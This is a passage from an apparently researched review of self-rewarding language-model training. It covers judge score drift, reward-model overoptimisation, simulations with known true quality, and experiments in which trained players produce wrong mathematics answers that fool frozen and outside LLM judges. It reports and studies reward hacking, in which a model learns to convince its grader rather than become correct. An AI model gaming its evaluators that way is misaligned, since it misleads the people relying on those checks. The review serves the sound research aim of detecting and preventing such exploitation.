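| Round 0 | 25.5% | 25.1% | 1,943 | 63.2% |
| Round 1 | 27.9% | 27.6% | 1,949 | 57.7% |
| Round 2 | 32.7% | 33.3% | 2,001 | 66.6% |
| Round 3 | 35.5% | 37.2% | 2,064 | 63.4% |
| Round 4 | 39.4% | 39.5% | 2,003 | 63.0% |

The outside win rate rose by 14 points while responses barely grew longer, so length explains much less of the gain here than it might in the 2024 self-rewarding run. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of harder questions, the score rose from 24.2% to 29.1%.

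Whether training the judge caused the improvement is less clear. A comparison run with length control but no meta-judge reached 35.5% on AlpacaEval, 4 points below the run with a meta-judge. That gap has a standard error of roughly 2.4 points if the two results are independent. On Arena-Hard the comparison run reached 27.3%, and the two runs' confidence intervals overlap. The judge's agreement with human rankings peaked in round 2, then fell back to about its starting level. Wu and colleagues attribute this to a growing difference between the model's own answers, on which the judge trains, and the human answers in the test.

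The comparison run also shows that the choice of outside score can change which model ranks higher. Setting length control to 0.3 in the fourth round, rather than leaving it off, lowered the raw win rate from 36.1% to 32.0% but raised the length-controlled win rate from 34.7% to 35.8%.

### Scores that crowd towards the top

Wu and colleagues also measured judge drift directly by having judges from successive rounds grade the original Llama 3 model's answers to a set of validation prompts. After two rounds, the average grade had risen from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, although the model that wrote the answers had not changed. In terms of the earlier split, the new judge scored the old player at least 0.6 points higher than the old judge did. A chart of the model's own grades would have shown that much improvement even if the player had learned nothing.

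The meta-judge was a likely cause of the judge's higher scores. It preferred the judgement with the higher score 63% of the time in round 1 and 98% of the time in round 2. Both judgements were of the same answer, so rewarding the higher score trained the judge to score higher without adding any information about quality.

The meta-judge also came to favour whichever judgement it read first, choosing it in 44% of comparisons in round 1 and 68% in round 2. When the two judgements gave equal scores, that share rose from 48% to 88%. The researchers had presented each pair in both orders and weighted wins to offset this bias, but they report that it persisted and limited further improvement in round 3.

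When scores crowd near the top of the scale, a judge becomes less useful even if its ranking is sound. With an average of 4.7 out of 5, a typical answer is only 0.3 points below full marks. The judges began giving grades such as 4.75 and 4.9, despite instructions to use whole numbers, and Wu and colleagues note that this preserved some distinctions among good answers. Still, they conclude that the drift towards high scores sped up saturation and made the judge worse at telling answers apart.

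A low number of usable training pairs is an easily measured sign of the same problem. When Yuan and colleagues left the grading examples out of the initial training, most grades converged on 4 and some replies had no readable grade. The two rounds produced 541 and 429 pairs, compared with 3,964 and 6,942 in the main run. A falling count can have other causes, such as easier prompts, so the next step is to plot the distribution of grades on a fixed set of answers.

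### Rankings that change between rounds

*CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) used changes in a judge's rankings as a warning signal. The current model and its predecessor ranked the same five answers to each prompt, and the score was the share of answer pairs that both put in the same order. Identical rankings score 1, and unrelated rankings would average 0.5.

Their judge was not a model with written grading instructions, which they found unreliable at this size. They scored each answer by how much more probable the current model made it than the initial model did:

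score = log P(answer | current model) − log P(answer | initial model)

For ordinary self-rewarding training on Llama 3, consistency was 0.39 between the first two judges and 0.46 between the next two. Both values are below chance, so each new judge reversed the order of more answer pairs than it kept. Training uses only the best and worst answers, and successive judges agreed on both for 3% and then 12% of prompts, compared with 5% for random rankings of five answers.

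*CREAM* is also the name of a training method that gives preference pairs less weight when consistency is low. With it, consistency rose to 0.73 and then 0.92. This is partly a result of the method itself, though, so it isn't independent evidence that the judge improved. Accuracy on five tests with known answers is better evidence:

| Average accuracy | Before self-rewarding | After 1 round | After 2 rounds |
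|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, ordinary | 80.2% | 81.0% | 80.7% |
| Llama 3, *CREAM* | 80.2% | 81.7% | 83.4% |
| Llama 2, ordinary | 49.4% | 48.0% | 40.1% |
| Llama 2, *CREAM* | 49.4% | 48.8% | 50.5% |

In the Llama 2 run, self-rewarding training clearly made the model worse. But the consistency figures are for Llama 3, where low consistency accompanied nearly flat accuracy under ordinary training. They can't show whether low consistency would have predicted the collapse in Llama 2.

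Low consistency can also have a harmless cause. The order of two equally good answers may change by chance, and an improved judge should disagree with its predecessor where the predecessor was wrong. Conversely, a judge can be highly consistent because it repeats the same mistake every round. Like agreement with human rankings, consistency also doesn't show whether a judge has become more or less lenient. It therefore has to be read together with average grades on fixed answers, and some human labels are needed to settle which judge is right when the judges disagree.

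### Preferred and rejected answers that grow alike

*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* reports a different warning sign, in the training pairs. A fixed judge, GPT-4o-mini, graded the preferred and rejected answers from each round of a Llama 3.1 run. The gap between the two grades shrank to about a ninth of its initial size by the last round. The model's internal representations of the two answers also became more similar.

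This matters because of how DPO learns. The size and direction of an update depend on

(1 − σ(r)) × [∇ log P(preferred) − ∇ log P(rejected)]

Here r measures how far the model already favours the preferred answer, relative to a reference model, and σ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. The bracket takes the direction that makes the preferred answer more probable and subtracts the direction that makes the rejected answer more probable. If the two answers have almost the same representation, these directions nearly cancel and the model learns little from the pair.

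To test this explanation, the researchers took the rejected answer from the starting model whenever its worst answer scored lower than the current model's worst. With this change alone, the length-controlled win rate after four rounds was 25.7%, compared with 19.9% for the ordinary method. This supports the idea that the pairs had become too similar, but a clearer contrast with the starting model could also train the player to produce more of whatever the judge scores highly.

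The earlier gains could still be real even though the gap shrank. In the last round, the ordinary method's length-controlled win rate rose from 17.5% to 19.9%, while its Arena-Hard score fell from 9.4% to 8.8%, a change well within the margin of error. The gap is better evidence of how much a model can still learn in a run than of how much it has really improved.

The gap alone also doesn't show what has changed. The player may be writing more uniform answers, which fits the growing similarity of the representations. The player's own judge may have become worse at finding the best and worst answers. Or the fixed grader, GPT-4o-mini, may be giving nearly everything close to full marks, which would narrow the gap even if real differences remained. Letting the fixed grader choose the best and worst of all seven candidate answers would help separate these explanations. If its choices are still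 far apart in quality while the player's are close together, the problem is the player's judge. If its choices are also close together, human readers can check whether the answers really are alike or whether the fixed grader is giving different answers similarly high scores.

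## Two simulations in which true quality is known

The evidence on self-rewarding models came from outside judges, a small human panel and tests on other tasks. None of these measured the true quality of the answers the models wrote during training. In a simulation, researchers define true quality themselves, hide it from the player, and compare it with the judge's score throughout the run. Over repeated rounds, the gap between the judge's score and true quality narrowed in one simulation and widened in another.

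### A large model in place of people

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to train chatbots. People choose the better of two answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the player trains to earn high scores from the reward model, which acts as the judge. Measuring how far the player exploits this judge would take a very large number of human labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost by letting a large fixed model, the gold reward model, stand in for people. The method has four steps:

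1. The player writes pairs of answers, and the gold model labels the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred.
2. The researchers train a smaller judge on these labels.
3. The player trains against the small judge and never receives a gold score.
4. The researchers score the player's outputs with both models and plot the two scores against the player's distance from its starting point.

Gao and colleagues used a gold model with 6 billion parameters and judges with 3 million to 3 billion. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) explain in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* that the judges are made smaller than the gold model to imitate real conditions, where human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully. Coste and colleagues also flipped 25% of the labels in some experiments, because human annotators often disagree at about that rate.

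The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = average of log [P(output | player) / P(output | starting model)]

A KL of 6 means that, on a geometric average over the player's own outputs, an output is about 400 times as probable under the player as under the starting model.

As the player moves away from its start, the judge's score keeps rising, while the gold score rises, peaks and then falls. Researchers call this overoptimisation. Gao and colleagues found simple formulas for the gold score, with d as the square root of the KL divergence:

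- for best-of-n sampling, where the judge picks the best of n answers and nobody retrains the player: gold score = d(α − βd)
- for reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets the initial gain and β sets how fast exploitation cancels it. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n gold score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5 and returns to zero when d is 5. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data on up to 1,000 answers per prompt, then tested its predictions on up to 60,000. Larger judges had smaller β.

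Random error in the judge can't explain the fall in true quality. Suppose the judge's score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. Picking high-scoring outputs then partly selects for noise, so only half of the gain in score is real, but true quality still rises. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike those the judge learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the judge's training data, the judge may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping. Fresh labels on the player's latest outputs should therefore reduce the fall, but not the share of the gain lost to noise.

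### Retraining the judge for four rounds

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this with a player of 410 million parameters, judges of 70 million and 160 million, and a gold model of 7 billion. In each of four rounds:

1. The current player wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model labelled the pairs.
2. A new judge, starting from the same base model every time, learned from the labels.
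3. The player trained against this judge for 6,000 steps, during which the judge stayed fixed.

Every 300 steps, the judge and the gold model both scored the player's answers to 2,000 instructions kept out of training. The researchers ran almost every configuration with eight random seeds, and one with four.

They varied which labels the judge learned from and where the player started each round. The best combination pooled the labels from all rounds and reset the player to its original state before each round. With it, the gap between the judge's score and the gold score narrowed from round to round, and the player reached higher gold scores at a given KL divergence from its original state. In round 1, the gold score fell below zero beyond a KL of about 200, but by round 4 it stayed positive at those distances. Gains flattened after about three rounds, and the player still exploited the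 judge slightly in every configuration.

Labels on the current player's outputs help even when their number stays the same. In the configuration with four seeds, the judge learned only from the newest 1,000 labels and still did far better in round 4 than in round 1. More data alone therefore can't explain the improvement with pooling, where the judge has 1,000 labels in round 1 and 4,000 in round 4. Pooled labels did give even higher gold scores than the newest labels alone, especially at KL values between 50 and 200.

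Round 1 may also be an unusually weak starting point. Gao and colleagues found that judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Their models were different, so the threshold may not apply here, but a judge trained on 1,000 comparisons has a lot of room to improve.

The flattening fits later work on the number of labels. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained judges on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score a player could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the same rule held for pooled labels, going from 1,000 to 2,000 would raise that score about two and a half times as much as going from 3,000 to 4,000. This is only a rough guide to repeated rounds, because Aouad and colleagues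 collected their labels once, from a single fixed model. A plain logarithm fitted their data almost as well and also implies quickly diminishing gains.

Gao and colleagues had made their own prediction for repeated rounds. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, and every new judge is as good as the last, the gains add up to

k × (d/k) × [α − β log(d/k)] = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Retraining the judge therefore adds βd log k to the gold score. The second round adds 0.69βd, the third 0.41βd and the fourth 0.29βd, so the gains again diminish.

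This calculation assumes that each round starts with the player from the previous round. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, players that carried on in this way did worst. When the judge learned from an equal sample of every round's labels, players that were reset improved each round, while players that carried on had average gold scores no higher than zero in rounds 3 and 4. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to the outputs becoming less varied, which left little to choose from in later rounds. Starting each round partway between the old and new players worked better, but the seeds in which exploitation had gone furthest still didn't recover.

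### Why raw rewards are not comparable

A reward model trained on comparisons usually follows the Bradley–Terry model, with rewards in place of strengths, so its predicted preferences depend only on the difference between two rewards. One judge may give two answers rewards of 1 and 2, and another may give them 101 and 102. Both predict that people prefer the second answer 73% of the time. If the second judge replaces the first during a run, the average reward rises by 100 although no predicted preference has changed.

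The units can differ as well. A judge that doubles every reward makes more confident predictions but ranks all answers in the same order. Wolf and colleagues therefore standardise the rewards before comparing judges:

standardised reward = (reward − mean) / standard deviation

Two judges that differ only by an added constant and a positive multiplier then give identical scores.

If researchers recalculate the mean and standard deviation on each round's outputs, the average standardized score is zero every round, which hides any progress. To track progress, they can instead calculate both figures once for each judge, on the same fixed set of outputs, and use them to standardize all of that judge's scores. Gao and colleagues did something similar when they shifted each judge's rewards so that the starting player averaged zero.

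In an invented example, the old judge's rewards for the starting player's answers have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the new judge's have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4. The new player averages 3 under the old judge and 16 under the new one. Most of this difference of 13 comes from the change of scale. The new player is 1 standard deviation above the starting player under the old judge and 1.5 above it under the new one, which leaves only a difference of 0.5 to explain.

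Standardising removes any general change in leniency. For a judge trained on comparisons, this loses no useful information, because the overall level of its scores is arbitrary. But a mark out of 5 under written criteria has a fixed meaning, at least in principle. Standardised grades would have hidden the rise that Wu and colleagues measured on unchanged answers. Studies that use this kind of judge therefore also need to report the raw average on fixed answers.

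### Differences that averages hide

Two judges can give scores with the same mean and standard deviation and still reward very different things. Suppose both sets of scores are standardised to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The gold model gives half of the outputs −1 and half +1, while the small judge gives 90% of them −1/3 and the other 10% a score of 3. Training pushes the player towards the highest-scoring outputs, so the few scores of 3 have a large influence on what it learns. If the small judge overrates those outputs, the player will learn to produce more like them.

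Wolf and colleagues looked for such differences with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares whole distributions of scores. It uses a similarity function, here

k(a, b) = exp[−(a − b)² / 2]

which is 1 for equal scores and close to 0 for scores far apart. If a and a′ are two scores from the gold model, and b and b′ are two from the judge, then

MMD² = average k(a, a′) + average k(b, b′) − 2 × average k(a, b)

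When the two distributions are the same, scores from different models are as similar as scores from the same model, and the result is zero. In the example, the result is 0.568 + 0.821 − 2 × 0.552, or about 0.28.

In the main configuration, the discrepancy fell early in each round as the player's outputs came to resemble those in the judge's training data, then rose as they moved away from that data. The rise was fastest in round 1 but occurred in every round. It occurred even in rounds where the average scores had moved close together, so the averages alone would have made the later judges look safer than they were.

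The method can miss large errors because it ignores which output received which score. If the judge in the example gave +1 to every output that the gold model scored −1, and −1 to the rest, the two distributions would match and the discrepancy would be zero, even though the judge was wrong about every output. Judges trained only on the newest labels had a consistently low discrepancy in round 4, yet judges trained on pooled labels produced better players. A rank correlation between the judge's and the gold model's scores for the same outputs would detect such mismatches.

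### A toy world with 4,096 outputs

In Wolf and colleagues' simulation, the judge gets new outside labels every round, but many self-play systems provide none. *A Tiny, Exact Lab for Judge-Policy Self-Play* (Sarr, 2026), a personal blog post with public code, simulates a loop without such labels. Each output is a sequence of four symbols from an alphabet of eight, so there are only 8⁴ = 4,096 possible outputs, each with a fixed true quality. The player and the judge are small neural networks, and the judge starts with partial knowledge of true quality from earlier training.

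With so few outputs, Sarr could calculate the player's average quality exactly, by multiplying each output's true quality by its probability and adding the results. The judge's alignment is the rank correlation between its scores and true quality, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. With a language model, researchers can only estimate these figures from samples.

In the baseline, the player trained to raise the judge's score, and the judge then updated on the player's outputs without seeing their true quality. Across five seeds, true quality rose sharply in the first round and then almost stopped rising. Most seeds settled at about the same level, and one settled much lower. The judge's ranking moved away from true quality, fastest at the start. Meanwhile, the judge's average score for the player's outputs kept rising until the end of the run.

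The earlier split of a score into two terms helps explain this rise. By round 3, the player produced nearly the same output every time, and in most seeds its quality had hardly moved since round 1. A player that barely changes can gain little under a fixed judge, so most of the later rise must come from changes in the judge. Re-scoring the outputs with the saved starting judge would show exactly how much, but Sarr doesn't report this.

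Sarr also tried several changes to the loop. The table gives the averages at the end of the run.

| Condition | Player's true quality | Judge's alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.594 | 0.449 |
| Frozen judge | 1.610 | 0.718 |
| Average of several judges | 1.747 | 0.480 |
| Judge reset at intervals | 1.770 | 0.718 |
| Slower judge updates | 1.912 | 0.674 |
| Slower updates and some true labels | 1.977 | 0.715 |
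| Oracle grounding | 2.214 | 0.993 |

Freezing the judge kept its alignment at 0.718 but made the final player only slightly better than the baseline's. Drift therefore did little harm to the baseline player, though it made the score useless as a measure of progress. A judge with a correlation of 0.718 over all 4,096 outputs can still make serious errors on the highest-scoring ones, which are the ones a trained player ends up producing.

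In the "oracle grounding" condition, Sarr continually corrected the judge with true quality. The player then reached 2.214, so the plateau near 1.6 was not a limit of the toy world or of the player. Sarr treats this condition as an upper bound, because nobody training a real system has access to true quality.

In Sarr's view, the best practical change was to update the judge once for every 10 updates of the player, which raised quality to 1.912. About half of that gain could come from removing the one bad seed, which is mainly how averaging several judges brought quality to 1.747. The result is also the best of three that Sarr tried, with updates every 2, 5 and 10 steps, and the table doesn't show the spread between seeds.

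Sarr argues that the gain arises because a slower judge drifts less and leaves the player more time to explore. This explanation is also incomplete, since a frozen judge doesn't drift at all and produced a worse player. Some movement in the judge may help by pushing the player away from a mediocre solution, which would also fit the modest gain from resetting the judge at intervals. We need separate tests to learn whether language models behave this way, such as the comparison with a frozen judge that Chu and colleagues ran.

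### Falling variety as a warning sign

The loss of variety in both simulations is useful for detection because researchers can measure it without knowing true quality. The standard measure is entropy:

H = −Σ P(output) × log P(output)

Raising e to the power H gives the effective number of outputs. This is 4,096 for a player that chooses evenly among Sarr's 4,096 outputs, and about 1.15 for one that chooses a single output 99% of the time and spreads the remaining 1% evenly over the others.

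Researchers can estimate a language model's entropy by sampling answers to fixed prompts and averaging the negative logarithm of their probabilities. Longer answers usually have higher total entropy, so an increase in length can hide a loss of variety. Dividing the entropy by the number of words or word-pieces helps, as does counting the distinct answers the model gives to the same prompt.

Low variety slows learning because the preferred and rejected answers grow alike, as they did in the self-rewarding runs. In Sarr's baseline, the loss of variety also meant that the judge kept training on a small and shrinking part of the output space.

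Entropy can fall for good reasons, since a player that has learned to solve a mathematics problem should give the same final answer every time. Falling entropy is a warning sign when the judge's score rises but no outside measure improves. In the baseline, variety had almost disappeared by round 3 while the judge's score was still rising, so entropy would have given an early reason to stop and check.

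### What outside labels changed

The most obvious difference between the case where the gap narrowed and the case where it widened is the source of the judge's information. Wolf and colleagues' judge learned from 1,000 new gold labels each round. The judge in Sarr's baseline learned only from the player's outputs, so nothing in the loop could correct its errors. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same danger in larger systems, where a judge and player that adapt to each other without outside information can settle on shared shortcuts.

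The two experiments differ in many other ways, though. Wolf and colleagues trained a new judge from the same base model each round, kept it fixed while the player trained, and reset the player in their best configuration. Sarr updated the same judge after every step and never reset the player. Any of these differences could have contributed to the opposite results.

Comparisons within Sarr's experiment are cleaner. Oracle grounding gave the judge access to true quality in the same toy world, and both quality and alignment rose well above the baseline. Adding a small set of correctly labelled outputs to the slower-update condition raised quality from 1.912 to 1.977, a much smaller gain. Sarr likens this addition to Wu and colleagues' meta-judge, but the meta-judge used no outside labels. The result therefore supports occasional human labelling more than it supports having a model check its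 own judgements.

Outside labels don't guarantee success either. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) simulates a player that chooses a point in a ten-dimensional space, with true quality highest at one point. The judge, a small neural network, retrained after each round on the true quality of recent choices, from a store of only 50. The player first moved towards the best point and then drifted away from it. The drift was most likely when the judge was too small to represent true quality, and a larger judge often improved the outcome considerably. Correct labels reveal the judge's errors on past outputs, but a judge that can't fit all the labels will keep making errors somewhere, and the player can move there.

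### How close the simulations are to self-play

The table compares the main configuration of each simulation with the self-rewarding models that Yuan and colleagues trained.

| | Wolf and colleagues | Sarr's baseline | Self-rewarding models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Answering instructions | Choosing four symbols | Answering instructions |
| New outside labels for the judge | Every round | None | None |
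| Player and judge | Separate models | Separate models | One model |
| Player at the start of a round | Reset | Carries on | Carries on |
| True quality | Gold model's score | Known exactly | Unknown |

Wolf and colleagues' simulation is closer to real training in that its models write answers in ordinary language. But its main finding, the narrowing gap, depends on labels that a self-rewarding loop doesn't have, so it is better evidence about a system whose developers collect new human judgements every round. The models are also very small, and the simulation ran for only four rounds.

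Sarr's loop is closer to self-play in design, since the judge changes along with the player and gets no outside correction. But it has no language or prompts, and a network can settle on one of 4,096 outputs far faster than a language model can exhaust the ways of answering a question. Sarr suggests that this is why progress stopped after one round rather than the three or four often reported for larger systems. The experiment shows that a judge's score can keep rising after quality stops improving, but its figures can't be used to estimate how often this happens in language models or how large the gap becomes.

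The gold model is also a simplified substitute for people. It gives the same verdict every time by fixed standards, while people disagree with one another and can become stricter over the years. Gao and colleagues add that human labels can differ from what people actually want, for instance when an answer only looks right. In the simulation, the gold model's labels count as the truth, so a judge that copied it perfectly would show no gap, even if both gave high scores to answers that a careful reader would reject.

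## An unchanged judge fooled by a trained player

In the simulations, researchers had to decide what counted as true quality. School mathematics problems avoid this step because they have known answers. Zhou's *More Convincing, Not More Correct* uses such answers, hidden from both player and judge, to audit a self-play run. It also includes a test with a judge that never changes, which separates the player's exploitation of the judge from drift in the judge itself.

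### The hidden answer check

Zhou ran the self-judging loop described earlier on GSM8K questions, with players from Alibaba's open Qwen3 model family. The judge saw the question, the player's working and the final answer. Zhou instructed it to solve the problem independently and score whether the final answer was correct.

Before and after training, the player also answered 1,319 questions that were not in the training set. A program removed differences in format and counted only final answers that exactly matched those in the dataset. The table gives averages over three runs of the 4-billion-parameter model.

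| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's pass rate | 0.716 | 0.938 |
| Accuracy | 0.209 | 0.202 |
| Judge–truth gap | 0.507 | 0.735 |

The fall in accuracy is within sampling error, because accuracy measured on 1,319 questions has a standard error of about 0.011. The player answered about one in five questions correctly throughout, but by the end the judge accepted nearly all of its answers.

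The starting figures help explain this. The judge accepted 0.716 of the answers, but only 0.209 of all answers were correct, so at least 71% of the accepted answers were wrong. If the training questions gave similar results, most of the preferred answers in the first training pairs were also wrong, and the update made answers like them more likely.

### The same judge before and after

Zhou also reports that the base judge, frozen at its starting state, had a false-positive rate of 0.65 on the 4B player's wrong answers before the player's training and 0.89 after.

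This comparison used 128 test questions, and the player's accuracy on them was about 0.30 at both the start and the end. A single run produced only about 90 wrong answers, but the rise is still around four times its standard error. The rise also added about 0.17 to the frozen judge's pass rate, since wrong answers contributed about 0.45 (0.70 × 0.65) at the start and 0.62 (0.70 × 0.89) at the end.

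The judge did not change, so drift cannot explain any of this increase. The player had moved towards wrong answers that the judge was already prone to accept.

### The gap and its ceiling

Write a for accuracy, T for the judge's true-positive rate and F for its false-positive rate. The earlier formula for the pass rate is then aT + (1 − a)F, and subtracting a gives the judge–truth gap:

gap = (1 − a)F − a(1 − T)

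The term (1 − a)F is the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted, and a(1 − T) is the share that are right but rejected. Since a(1 − T) can't be negative and F can't exceed 1,

gap ≤ (1 − a)F ≤ 1 − a

The gap can be at most one minus accuracy, and it reaches that ceiling only when the judge accepts every answer. For the trained 4B player, the ceiling is 1 − 0.202 = 0.798, and the measured gap of 0.735 is 92% of it. Before training, the gap was 64% of its ceiling at that point.

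Dividing the inequality by 1 − a shows that F is at least gap ÷ (1 − a), so these percentages mean the judge must have accepted at least 64% of wrong answers before training and at least 92% after it. Calculating this minimum requires only the pass rate and the accuracy.

The ceiling is the largest gap possible, and the actual gap may be smaller. A player that is right 95% of the time can't have a gap above 0.05, however poor its judge is. A player that is right 20% of the time could have a gap as large as 0.80. Zhou concludes that the danger is greatest for players working near the limit of their ability, where accuracy is low.

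A gap of zero doesn't prove that the judge is accurate. If half of the answers are right, and the judge accepts 70% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones, its pass rate is 0.50 and the gap is zero, but it is wrong about 30% of the answers.

### Three error measures to report separately

A judge's discrimination is its true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often. After training, the 4B judge's discrimination on the full test set was 0.06. Given the pass rate and accuracy, this implies the judge accepted about 99% of right answers and 93% of wrong ones.

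*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, explains why this number matters for training. When errors depend only on whether an answer is right, the average reward for a right answer exceeds that for a wrong one by T − F, so at 0.06 the reward hardly favours right answers.

Discrimination needs to be read alongside the two acceptance rates it is calculated from. Zhou had Llama 3.1 8B judge programs written by a small Qwen3 model, and hidden tests determined which programs worked. Under strict instructions, the judge accepted 10% of correct programs and no wrong ones. Under more balanced instructions, it accepted 97% of correct programs and 92% of wrong ones. Discrimination was 0.10 or lower both times, although the judge had gone from rejecting nearly everything to accepting nearly everything. If the instructions changed between rounds, the pass rate could therefore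 jump hugely with little change in discrimination.

These rates also depend on which answers researchers use to measure them. Gupta and Joshi point out that most published error rates come from a fixed set of outputs, while a judge in training faces outputs that keep changing. In one study they cite, a judge without reference answers correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% from stronger ones. Zhou's frozen judge had the same problem within a single loop, where the rate of 0.65 measured before training was far too low for the answers it saw afterwards. Researchers can detect judge drift with old saved answers, but they need fresh, checked answers from each round to detect exploitation.

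### Other rewards and other sizes

Zhou also trained a player with the exact-match check as its reward. Accuracy again stayed roughly flat, and Zhou attributes the inflation in the main runs to the judge's verdicts rather than the training algorithm. But since the player learned almost nothing even with a perfect reward, we can't conclude from this experiment that the faulty judge prevented real learning.

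The inflation appeared at every model size. Each model in this table judged its own answers to the 128-question subset.

| Size | Accuracy | False-positive rate before | Pass rate after | Gap after | Ceiling after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 0.180 → 0.159 | 0.673 | 0.794 | 0.635 | 0.841 |
| 4B | 0.305 → 0.299 | 0.652 | 0.909 | 0.609 | 0.701 |
| 8B | 0.320 → 0.331 | 0.441 | 0.951 | 0.620 | 0.669 |
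| 14B | 0.422 → 0.391 | 0.608 | 0.922 | 0.531 | 0.609 |

The 8B judge began with the lowest false-positive rate but ended closest to its ceiling, at 93%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a larger judge, because the player was larger too.

Best-of-n sampling, which involves no training, can produce a similar gap. The 1.7B model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and also acted as judge. As the number of programs to choose from rose from 1 to 16, the gap grew from 0.20 to 0.588, while the share of chosen programs that passed the hidden tests rose only from 0.27 to 0.29.

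### Errors that other judges share

The 4B player's wrong answers also fooled models other than its own judge, which suggests that the player had not merely found that judge's quirks. Zhou had Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 3 12B re-score the player's answers. After training, one of these judges accepted 57% of the wrong answers, and the other accepted 92%, up from 76%. A 14B Qwen3 judge accepted 77%.

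The judges also tended to accept the same wrong answers. In one run, the Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges all accepted 581 of them, or 55%, compared with about 497 if their errors had been independent. After training, 255 answers became newly accepted by all three judges, including 117 that no judge had accepted before. Requiring a unanimous verdict therefore gives less protection than the judges' separate error rates suggest.

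Training the player with this panel as the reward raised the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted from 41% to 73%, with no change in accuracy. The player also got better at fooling a 14B judge that took no part in the training. That judge accepted 85% of the wrong answers, up from 56%.

### Five runs with a different player

Zhou then repeated the loop with Gemma 3 12B as both player and judge, in five runs that differed only in their random seed. An unchanged Qwen3 4B judge re-scored three of those runs.

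| Run | Gemma judge's pass rate | Accuracy | Qwen judge's false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.652 → 0.813 | 0.242 → 0.234 | 0.345 → 0.617 |
| 2 | 0.656 → 0.863 | 0.242 → 0.234 | 0.345 → 0.638 |
| 3 | 0.652 → 0.598 | 0.242 → 0.230 | 0.345 → 0.310 |
| 4 | 0.652 → 0.816 | 0.242 → 0.254 | – |
| 5 | 0.652 → 0.641 | 0.242 → 0.242 | – |

Three of the five runs showed inflation, so a single run without it is weak evidence that a set-up is safe. The Qwen judge's false-positive rate rose in both inflated runs it re-scored and fell slightly in the one uninflated run it re-scored, which is good evidence that the judge was responding to a change in the answers.

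Output length was another sign. Before training, the length limit cut off 14% of outputs. That rose to 40–44% in the inflated runs but was only 12% and 23% in the other two. Anyone can monitor this share without an answer key, although longer outputs don't by themselves prove exploitation.

No inflation appeared on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Zhou's result therefore doesn't hold for every loop in which a model judges itself, even among tasks with known answers.

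### Making the judge answer first

Zhou also made the judge much harder to fool by having it write down its own answer before comparing it with the player's. The player's answer passed only if the two matched. The judge accepted 1.2% of wrong answers this way, compared with 71.9% when it was only told to recompute the answer. It could see the player's answer in both cases.

A judge that solves the problem independently accepts a wrong answer only when it has made the same mistake. Its false-positive rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate, which was about 0.07 here. The rate of 0.719 shows that the player's answer was influencing the verdict. Zhou used a similar method as the training reward, hiding the player's answer until the judge had solved the problem. The judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but the player's accuracy still didn't improve.

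*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026), a direct reply, tested the method of making the judge answer first on four small coding tasks. A program repeatedly selected the solutions that scored best on visible tests and with a judge, while hidden tests measured correctness. On one task, 90 of 96 solutions in one run and 93 of 96 in another scored highly but failed the hidden tests, and making the judge answer first reduced both counts to zero. On another task, it raised the counts from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. The judge's own solution to that task was wrong, so the method rewarded agreement with its mistake. The study is very small, and Gozel declares a competing interest as the founder of a company that assesses automated evaluators. But Zhou's coding results agree with it. Answering first helped the larger judges and slightly hurt the 1.7B judge, which could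 solve few of the problems.

The benefit can also be much smaller. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) reports that telling judges to answer image-based questions themselves first increased their rejection of wrong answers by only 13%. This changed only the prompt, whereas Zhou's method also requires a match before the judge accepts an answer.

### A replication with ordinary working

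Zhou's paper is a single-author preprint, and its main experiment kept accuracy artificially low by making the player reply in a fixed format with its reasoning mode switched off. With reasoning on, the same 4B model solved 93% of the problems, which would have lowered the ceiling from about 0.80 to 0.07. The large gap was therefore measured on a severely handicapped player.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026), another single-author preprint, removed this restriction. Two small Qwen2.5 players wrote ordinary worked solutions to GSM8K problems and trained against frozen judges that saw no reference answers. The table shows four of the 12 player-judge pairings, with results on 200 test problems at the start and after 150 training steps.

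| Judge | Player | Accuracy | Judge's pass rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 0.33 → 0.09 | 0.68 → 1.00 | 0.35 → 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 0.33 → 0.25 | 0.57 → 0.91 | 0.24 → 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 0.33 → 0.33 | 0.47 → 0.58 | 0.14 → 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 0.61 → 0.61 | 0.66 → 0.78 | 0.05 → 0.17 |

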